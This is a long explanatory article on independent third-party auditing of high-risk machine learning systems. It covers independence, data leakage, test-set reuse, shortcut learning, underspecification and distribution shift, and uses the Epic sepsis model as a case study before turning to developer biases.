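# Independent audit of high-risk machine learning systems, and the limits of developers reviewing their own work

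## What is a third-party audit of a machine learning system?

A third-party audit of a machine learning system is a systematic, evidence-based examination of the system, or of the organisation that makes it, by a body independent of both the developer and the customer. The auditor compares the evidence with a criterion set before the audit starts, such as a published standard or a developer's claim that "this software finds nine cancers in ten". Financial auditors check company accounts in a similar way, and testing laboratories check children's toys.

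The main check on most machine learning systems is self-review, in which the organisation that built the system also examines it, sometimes through a separate internal team. Whether self-review is enough matters most for high-risk systems, meaning those whose errors can kill, injure or seriously wrong people. Common examples are software that looks for breast cancer in X-ray images and software that drives a car. Legal definitions of the term vary.

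### How developers train and test a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers use examples to set the weights, instead of writing out rules as engineers do for ordinary software. To build a model that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), they feed in images from women whose later diagnosis they know. A training algorithm compares the model's outputs with the diagnoses and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times.

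Developers normally divide their examples into three sets. They use training data to set the model's weights. They use validation data, which stays out of training, to compare versions of the model, decide when to stop training and choose the settings that training does not change. They should leave test data untouched until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished model will do on new cases. Keeping the sets separate guards against overfitting, where a model matches the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on others. *The Machine Learning Audit* (Clark, 2018) puts the split between training and test data among the most important items on an auditor's checklist, and gives 80% for training and 20% for testing as the traditional proportion.

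Test data usually comes from the same hospitals, scanners and patients as the training data. External validation is a harder test in which someone runs the finished model on data from places, people or equipment not involved in building it. Either the developer or an outsider can do this, so a product with good external validation may never have had a third-party audit.

A model of this kind typically produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the operating threshold, which is the lowest score that leads to action. In breast screening, the threshold determines which women the clinic calls back for further tests. The table shows an invented example in which 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer.

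| | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | Healthy women left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Higher threshold | 75 | 25 | 297 | 9,603 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags: 90% at the lower threshold and 75% at the higher one. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly leaves alone, here 90% and 97%. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who gets called back, 10.8% against 3.7%. (Machine learning papers often use "recall" for sensitivity, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

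Both rows show the same model at different thresholds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cancers, so a developer's claim about sensitivity means little without the corresponding threshold and specificity. Overall accuracy, the share of all women whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide. It rises from 90% to almost 97% at the higher threshold, even though the model misses 15 more cancers, and a program that never flagged anybody would score 99%. A Brookings article on fairness in machine learning makes the general point that accuracy gives an incomplete picture of false positives and false negatives, and of how each harms the person concerned.

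### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and assurance

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, such as running the mammogram model on 5,000 images and counting the cancers it misses. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for instance that none of those 5,000 images came from a hospital that supplied training data. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party reports against stated claims or standards, and it can include both evaluation and verification.

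Certification is a formal public statement by an authorized body that a product or its maker meets a standard. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, cites a comment that the public learns from certificates how reliable a system is, while engineers use internal assessments to improve it during development.

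All this work is meant to produce assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, held by people who cannot check it themselves. Some writers use the word for an activity instead. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows from accounting and treats an audit as one part of assurance. In its account, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for breaches of the rules. Assurance also covers the process that led to the outcomes, runs throughout development and helps the developer fix problems. The accountancy body ICAEW uses "assurance engagement" for a commissioned job done under the international standard ISAE 3000. Such a job could cover either the controls around a model or the model's outputs.

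"Validation" also has more than one meaning. Software engineers pair it with verification, and NASA's *IV&V Overview* gives the usual definitions. Verification means checking whether the team is building the product right, and validation means checking whether it is building the right product. Neither has much to do with the validation data that developers use for tuning.

### First, second and third parties

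Auditors conventionally classify reviews by who carries them out, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this classification to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, the customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that the product meets the contract. A public body buying facial recognition software might test it for bias in this way. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the product, usually against a standard that it did not write for that audit.

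Sources differ on who counts as a third party. Raji and colleagues give two examples of third-party audits: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewing a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and a non-profit that Facebook commissioned to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. They add that some people would call a consultant paid by the company a third party but would not call the review "external", a word they reserve for reviewers with no job or contract at the company. Kim and colleagues use a much broader definition that includes anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Under their definition, an employee from another department could carry out a third-party assessment, which the definition at the head of this section would class as self-review.

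Sources also disagree about whether journalists and academics who test a system uninvited are auditing it. Raji and colleagues say that such work is influential but not conventionally considered auditing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the word "audit" for the best-known case, in which the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for the US justice system.

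### The four parts of independence

Because the labels leave so much unclear, it helps to ask what a reviewer is independent of. Software engineers worked on this question well before machine learning became common. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides independence into financial, managerial and technical parts, and NASA still uses this division. Because so much in machine learning depends on the data, it makes sense to split the technical part in two, which gives four parts: money, management, data and assumptions.

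A reviewer is financially independent if the developer does not control its income or budget. It is independent in management if it decides what to examine, how and when to examine it, and what to report. It has independent data if it collects its own evidence, or can at least confirm that the developer's evidence is genuine and complete. Independence in assumptions is harder to define, but it requires the reviewer to work out for itself what the system is for and how it might fail, preferably using its own tools.

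A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. At the time of the Shuttle study, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and took no orders from the Shuttle programme, so the National Research Council judged it managerially independent. But the Shuttle programme paid for part of the office's checking, so it was not financially independent. The FDA is managerially independent of device makers, but Raji and colleagues describe it as largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data.

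In a more recent case, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR ran its own suite of software tasks and so produced much of its own evidence. However, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says that both sides understood this review to cover confidentiality only, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

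Assumptions are the easiest part to overlook, since two organisations with separate owners and budgets can still make the same assumptions and miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) quantify this in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* If developer and reviewer each miss a certain fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.3, both miss the fault 9% of the time with no correlation, about 20% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and 30% of the time at full correlation, the same as with no reviewer at all.

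Ghanem and Al-Bander are mainly concerned about AI systems that audit other AI systems built on the same underlying model, because their failures are likely to be highly correlated. Human teams can have this problem too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. They therefore propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales (who controls the auditor, which components the auditor and system share, and who could have altered the evidence) and using the lowest grade for the whole audit.

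### How the idea developed

Outside groups have checked critical software for decades. The 1993 Shuttle report describes how the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine programme and a separate laboratory check it. The US Air Force told the report's committee that independent checkers found errors that would otherwise have gone undetected, and that their mere presence made developers more careful. But it had also found that the further the checkers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to arrive.

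Andrew Clark's 2018 article, published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors, was an early attempt to apply audit practice to machine learning. Clark, then an auditor at the bank Capital One, found no standard procedure and proposed basing one on CRISP-DM, a common description of how data scientists work. The auditor follows its six steps: understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. At the evaluation step, the auditor makes up test cases, such as loan applicants who differ in postcode, income and ethnicity, and looks for unintended patterns in the results. The auditor can do this without knowing how the model works internally. Clark was writing for audit departments in general, and the method does not require an outside auditor.

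*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, argued for internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny. It pointed out that external audits tended to come after a system had already affected people, and that outsiders could often see only a model's outputs. Employees could examine training data and intermediate versions, and could stop a product before launch.

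Two years later, Raji and different co-authors examined third-party audits in *Outsider Oversight*. They argued that policy proposals had concentrated on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. Drawing on finance, environmental protection and health care, they concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable, and that much would depend on who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standards apply and whether the results become public.

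In 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, accepted that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and appropriate for many developers, but considered them unlikely to be sufficient by themselves. The first question on its list for audits is whether the system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues extended the idea of independent audits to "frontier" AI, the general-purpose models within about a year of the state of the art. They want auditors to have deep access to confidential information and to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR.

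In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* described a shift from testing models through external interfaces towards placing evaluators inside companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these give less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. However, the review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) found that most published AI audits lack an external, independent auditor. Fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard, and about two-thirds of the audits are concepts or proposals.

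### The argument in five premises

Monitaur's *A brief introduction to Machine Learning Assurance* makes a very short case for outside audit. Monitaur sells software for machine learning assurance, and Clark became its chief technology officer. The paper argues that errors can enter even a thorough process and that individual and group biases affect it, so high-risk models should be put into use only with objective third-party assurance. It names autonomous vehicles and cancer screening as areas where too little scrutiny can be fatal. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

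1. Careful work leaves faults that the developer's own tests do not show. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders in.

2. Bias adds to these faults, and good intentions do not remove it. The term covers individual habits of judgement as well as group pressures. Brundage and colleagues mention groupthink, and the pull of launch dates on the people who must decide whether a product is safe.

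3. Outsiders with enough access find a material share of the faults that remain. Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States, which found safety problems in AI models that the developers then addressed before release.

4. For high-risk systems, the harm that an audit avoids justifies what it costs. The costs include fees, staff time and delay, and they rise with the level of assurance. The premise makes no claim about systems whose errors are merely annoying.

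5. Auditors can be kept independent, even though the developer often chooses them, pays them and controls what they see. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry.

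## Why does careful development still leave serious faults?

Suppose an honest, competent developer in no hurry keeps its test data separate, tests the finished model and reports the score accurately. From that score, we can conclude only that the model will probably do about as well on new cases from the same source, judged against the same kind of labels (the recorded right answers). Patients and road users also need the model to work in places that supplied no data, and they need the labels to record what matters to them. Deadlines and favourite theories make real teams worse at noticing what the test doesn't cover, but several kinds of fault would go unnoticed even without those pressures.

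### Data leakage

Sometimes the test data are less separate from the training data than the developer thinks. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship will not hold when people use the model, so the test score is usually too high.

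They describe eight types of data leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data, and the crudest of these is having no test set. A subtler one can arise when cancers are rare in the data and the developer adds slightly altered copies of the cancer images to give the model enough examples. If the developer does this before splitting the data, versions of one image can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model gets credit for recognising an image it was trained on. Duplicate records have the same effect, as does using the whole dataset to choose the model's inputs.

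In another type, the model uses inputs it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In the remaining three types, the test data do not match the claim made about the model. The test records may predate the training data even though the model is meant to predict the future, the training and test sets may contain samples from the same patients, or the test cases may be unrepresentative. A study of autism diagnosis, for instance, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

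Leakage is common in published research. By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that identified 294 affected papers. The May 2024 version of the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* includes 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers. In radiology, the field closest to cancer screening, one review on the list found pitfalls in 16 of 62 papers and another in 39 of 50. The totals don't show what share of all papers have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected existing reviews rather than sampling papers at random. The totals are also probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers without examining the code or data.

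Companies can try a product on a small scale to see whether it performs as expected, a safeguard that scientists often lack, but this does not always catch serious faults. Kapoor and Narayanan note that leakage has led to exaggerated performance estimates even for tools that predict child maltreatment.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reanalysis shows how hard leakage is to spot. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a far older statistical method, but all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, so an auditor who sees only a developer's report would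 miss them too. Carelessness is not a good explanation either, since Narayanan says that he has had several such failures in his own work and will probably have more.

### Using the same test set many times

Even a properly separate test set becomes less informative as a developer reuses it. Suppose a team trains twenty models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. Each measured accuracy varies by chance, with a standard error of

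√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 0.95 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The team should therefore expect its best model to score about 90 + 1.87 × 0.95 = 91.8%. If it reports that score, it will claim an error rate of 8.2% when the true rate is 10%, and nobody will have done anything dishonest.

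The effect is larger when the cases that matter are rare. If the test set contains 100 cancers and each model has a true sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the best of the twenty models would appear to find nearly 96% of the cancers.

Both calculations assume that the models' errors are independent. Models that share a test set tend to fail on many of the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. If every pair of the twenty models had a correlation of *ρ*, the expected gain would be multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so with a correlation of 0.6 the best model would score about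 91.1%.

But developers rarely fix their list of models in advance. They look at the results and design the next model accordingly, so each new version carries a little information about the test set. According to Mania and colleagues, when *k* models are chosen in advance and tested on *n* cases, the scores can be off by on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). When models are chosen in response to earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*). Going from 20 models to 2,000 makes the first error about 1.6 times larger and the second ten times larger.

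Severe overfitting to reused test data seems to be rare. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an early theoretical treatment, cited competitions on the website Kaggle, where fresh test data frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused set. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that a large 2019 study of Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The 2025 paper's own analysis of automated searches for good training settings found no sign, in about 60% of the searches, that chasing a better score had led to a worse model on new data.

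Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the most direct test in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the combination that did best on the validation data with the one that did best on the test data. Choosing on the test data inflated the score on all five tasks, but the inflation was small compared with other chance effects, such as how the data was split, and both methods often picked the same model. When every model was tuned on the test data, the rankings hardly changed.

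This is less reassuring for someone comparing products from different companies, because one company may have tuned on its test data while another did not. Fregonara and colleagues call that comparison unfair and cite a 2026 study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

Researchers have used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for more than a decade. If reusing a test set did serious harm, the harm ought to show here. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on a new set of 10,000 images, which they built by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same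 labelling instructions.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues split such a fall into the parts due to overuse of the old test set, differences between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point. The better models, which were mostly later ones, lost slightly less, and each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Overuse should have had the opposite effect, hurting recent models most, because their developers had had more time to tune them to the old images. The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images.

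This is good evidence that years of reuse had not made ImageNet results worthless. A developer who used the old test set to choose between two models would usually have chosen correctly. But a hospital also needs to know how many cancers a model will miss, and it can't work that out from how the model ranks against others. Scores on the new ImageNet test set differed from the old ones by more than ten points, even though the people who built it knew exactly how the original was made and copied the process carefully.

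The ImageNet result may also not carry over fully to medicine. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests, on theoretical grounds, that it is harder to overfit by reusing a test set when a model must choose among many categories. ImageNet has a thousand categories, while a screening test usually has two.

### Shortcuts

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but not dependably elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was an excellent predictor of cancer in the photographs.

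Ordinary testing cannot expose the model's reliance on doctors' marks, because the test photographs come from the same clinics and contain the same doctors' marks. Removing this shortcut may lower the test score, since the marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which can be based on information that is not in the photograph. The shortcut fails when a clinic uses the model to help with diagnosis, before anyone has drawn on the patient.

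A developer can crop out the ink or test the same lesion with and without it, but only if somebody suspects the ink matters. People who have worked with the images for months may have stopped noticing it.

### Underspecification

In the ink example, the data favor the wrong solution. Data can also fail to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, a problem called underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and do equally well on the test data, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

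D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics, in which the two unknowns are the transmission rate *β* and the average number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early data reveal only that difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early case counts equally well. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. More data from the same weeks would not show which pair is right.

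Modern image classifiers have millions of adjustable weights, so models can easily score alike on one test and differently on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the weights' starting values and other chance elements of training. All 50 models scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's ordinary score gave little or no indication of how it would do on the damaged images. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, varied less on pixelated images but more on low-contrast ones.

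D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The versions' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Two versions gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that its small size was unlikely to explain the difference.

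A developer who has trained only one model cannot see this variation. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure performance separately for different groups, on deliberately altered data, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. These tests work well for dangers that somebody has thought of. A company can run them itself if it knows which cameras, patients and conditions its customers will have.

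### New populations and new equipment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it is later used on. Patients may be older or sicker, a hospital may buy a different scanner, or doctors may change how they record a diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that were trained on one hospital's X-rays and did not generalize to another's, because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

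Some shifts cause trouble even when the model works as well as before. In the invented screening example from the previous section, the lower threshold flagged 1,080 of 10,000 women, of whom 90 had cancer, or about one in twelve. Suppose the clinic moves to an area where cancer is half as common, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. It will flag 1,040 women, of whom 45 have cancer, or about one in 23. The developer's figures for sensitivity and specificity are still correct, but the clinic calls back about twice as many healthy women for each cancer it finds.

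Underspecification makes other shifts harder to predict. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, using data from a mainly British group. The scores did about equally well on other British people but varied much more on people whom the study classed as non-British. The correlation between the scores' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best score on British data would have been almost no help in picking a good one for the non-British group.

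External validation is a partial remedy. It gives evidence only about the places and periods it covers, so a model that passes validation at three hospitals can still fail at a fourth.

### A wrong specification

Testing on the right cases would reveal all the faults described so far, but not a wrong specification. The specification states what the system is supposed to do, and in machine learning much of it is implicit in the labels. If the labels are wrong, the model learns the wrong thing and still scores well on every test that uses those labels.

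Suppose a developer labels each mammogram by whether a radiologist called the woman back, because that information is easier to get than her later diagnosis. A model could match these labels perfectly and still miss every cancer the radiologists missed. More data would not help if its labels also recorded callbacks, even if it came from another country. Software engineers would call this verification without validation, because the developer has checked that the model matches its labels but not that it detects cancer.

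### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these faults occurred in one product that hundreds of American hospitals installed. Sepsis is a severe, often fatal reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculates every hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. This was a respectable effort by machine learning standards. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

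Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. An early warning could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 such patients among the 2,552 with sepsis.

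The main explanation was how Epic had defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model predicted when doctors would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. Repeating Epic's own test more carefully would therefore not have revealed the problem.

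University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 patients, in which the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The AUC dropped to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was also using a shortcut, relying on signs of the doctors' own suspicions in the recorded tests and treatments, much as the skin model relied on the ink.

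Distribution shift probably contributed too. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 11 sites, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

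A developer's own figures are sometimes accurate. Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, and found an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's internal testing. For Epic's end-of-life model, however, outside studies found an AUC of 0.76, where Epic had reported 0.89. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures alone which result was accurate.

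Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm and a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and hospitals can adapt it to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version beat the first at all four health systems in the study, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own estimate, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time.

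Even so, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to send an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the new version of the model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

Two other studies show how much an assessment of the new version depends on the scoring method. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same predictions in two ways. The usual way gives each hospital stay one score, the model's highest in the relevant period. The other way checks, for each prediction as it arrives, whether sepsis follows within a few hours, which is closer to what a doctor receiving alerts experiences. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues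 (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also used both methods.

| Outside study of version 2 | Where | Adapted to local data? | AUC per hospital stay | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four US health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals in one system | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
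| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals near Boston | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by stay overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, their per-stay method counts only the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. At the threshold Epic suggested for initial evaluation, they found about 6 false alerts for each true one when scoring by stay and 24 when scoring by hour. Their figure of 0.62 is much lower than the other two studies' results, perhaps because they used the model without local adaptation and measured its performance hour by hour. However, all three studies agree on the direction.

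Dutta and colleagues also varied the definition of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, three established definitions gave 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, and the model's AUC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. None of the three is simply correct, since they serve different purposes, namely hospital quality reporting, public health surveillance and clinical research. The AUC doesn't mean very much until someone decides which definition matters for the patients in question.

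### Which faults need new data, and which need new people?

New data are enough to expose some of these faults. Fresh test cases correct the overly optimistic results that come from reusing test data, and data from the hospital that plans to use a model reveal most of the effects of a different population or scanner. A developer can collect both, so these faults are a stronger reason for external validation than for outside auditors. Outside auditors do have a practical advantage, because a body that holds its own test data can keep the developer from tuning the model to them.

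Finding leakage requires someone to go through the data and code line by line, and a colleague who did not write the code may do this as well as an outsider. Shortcuts and underspecification are harder to find because new data will expose them only if those data differ from the original data in the right way. Choosing the right differences requires knowing how people will use the system. For example, a dermatology nurse might recognize surgical ink marks on skin as a possible shortcut before a programmer would.

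Finding a wrong specification almost always takes outside reviewers, because the developer's data, labels and tests all follow from the same idea of the task. The reviewers must also start from a different idea of the task. Reviewers who had accepted Epic's definition of sepsis would have repeated Epic's mistake on new patients.

The people who found the problem worked at a university whose hospital used Epic's software, so they were part of the customer and not third-party auditors in the strict sense. But they had their own patients' records and their own view of when sepsis begins. They published the result three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

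## How do individual and group biases shape the work?

Even honest developers with plenty of time can build a model with any of the faults in the previous section. In practice, deadlines, reputations and favourite ideas also influence what developers check and conclude. Bias here means a systematic lean in people's judgement. A model's outputs can be biased too, for example if it misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in another, but the developers' biases are only one possible cause.

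Building a mammogram model requires many judgements, and bias can affect any of them. The table gives an invented example for each step.

| Step | Example | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Everyone on the team is an engineer, and nobody asks what a false alarm does to a woman | Similarity within the team |
| Labelling the images | A radiologist reads the original report first and marks the image to agree with it | Anchoring |
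| Choosing a metric | The team settles on the metric that flatters its model, and sincerely thinks it the most relevant one | Motivated reasoning |
| Splitting the data | A low score prompts the team to check the split for mistakes, and a high score doesn't | Confirmation bias |
| Deciding when to stop | After two years on one design, the team gives it another six months instead of trying a simpler one | Escalation of commitment |
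| Setting the threshold | The team assumes that the sensitivity it measured will hold everywhere, and leaves no margin | Overconfidence |
| Analysing errors | The model keeps missing one kind of tumour, and the team comes to regard this as normal | Normalisation of deviance |
| Reporting | An engineer tells her manager about the good results and keeps a worrying one to herself | Reluctance to pass on bad news |

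Most research on these biases used students, accountants or managers as subjects. Studies of programmers are less common, and studies of people who build machine learning models are rare, so each study's participants matter as well as its findings.

### Framing the problem and labelling the data

A common worry is that programmers, who are mostly men from a few backgrounds, pass their own prejudices on to their models. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?*, a randomised experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Each engineer built a model to predict people's maths scores from the details on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people who were not in the training data. About 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, and another 60 were freelancers.

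The researchers randomly gave engineers either representative training data or data with realistic gaps in coverage. Some of the engineers with flawed data also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others received the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the gaps. The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives. To look for sex discrimination, they had every model score pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

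The flawed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers worked longer on it and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased models. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias for engineers who understood and applied it. But most didn't follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

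However, people of the same gender tended to make similar errors, and this was clearest among men. Suppose two models' errors both have a standard deviation of *σ*, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. If a team averages the two predictions, the standard deviation of the error becomes

*σ*√((1 + *ρ*)/2).

If two people's estimates each have an error of 10 points, averaging them reduces the error to 7.1 points when the errors are unrelated, but only to 8.9 when their correlation is 0.6. A mixed pair can therefore be more accurate than a pair of similar people, even if neither member is a better programmer. Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation about reviewers who miss the same faults uses the same reasoning.

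This is the best direct evidence about model developers, but the experiment left out much of their job. The bootcamp participants averaged little more than a year of work experience, and each engineer worked alone, so the experiment could not detect group pressure. The researchers also framed the problem and supplied the labels, so the engineers did not choose what to predict, which is where an all-male team might do the most harm.

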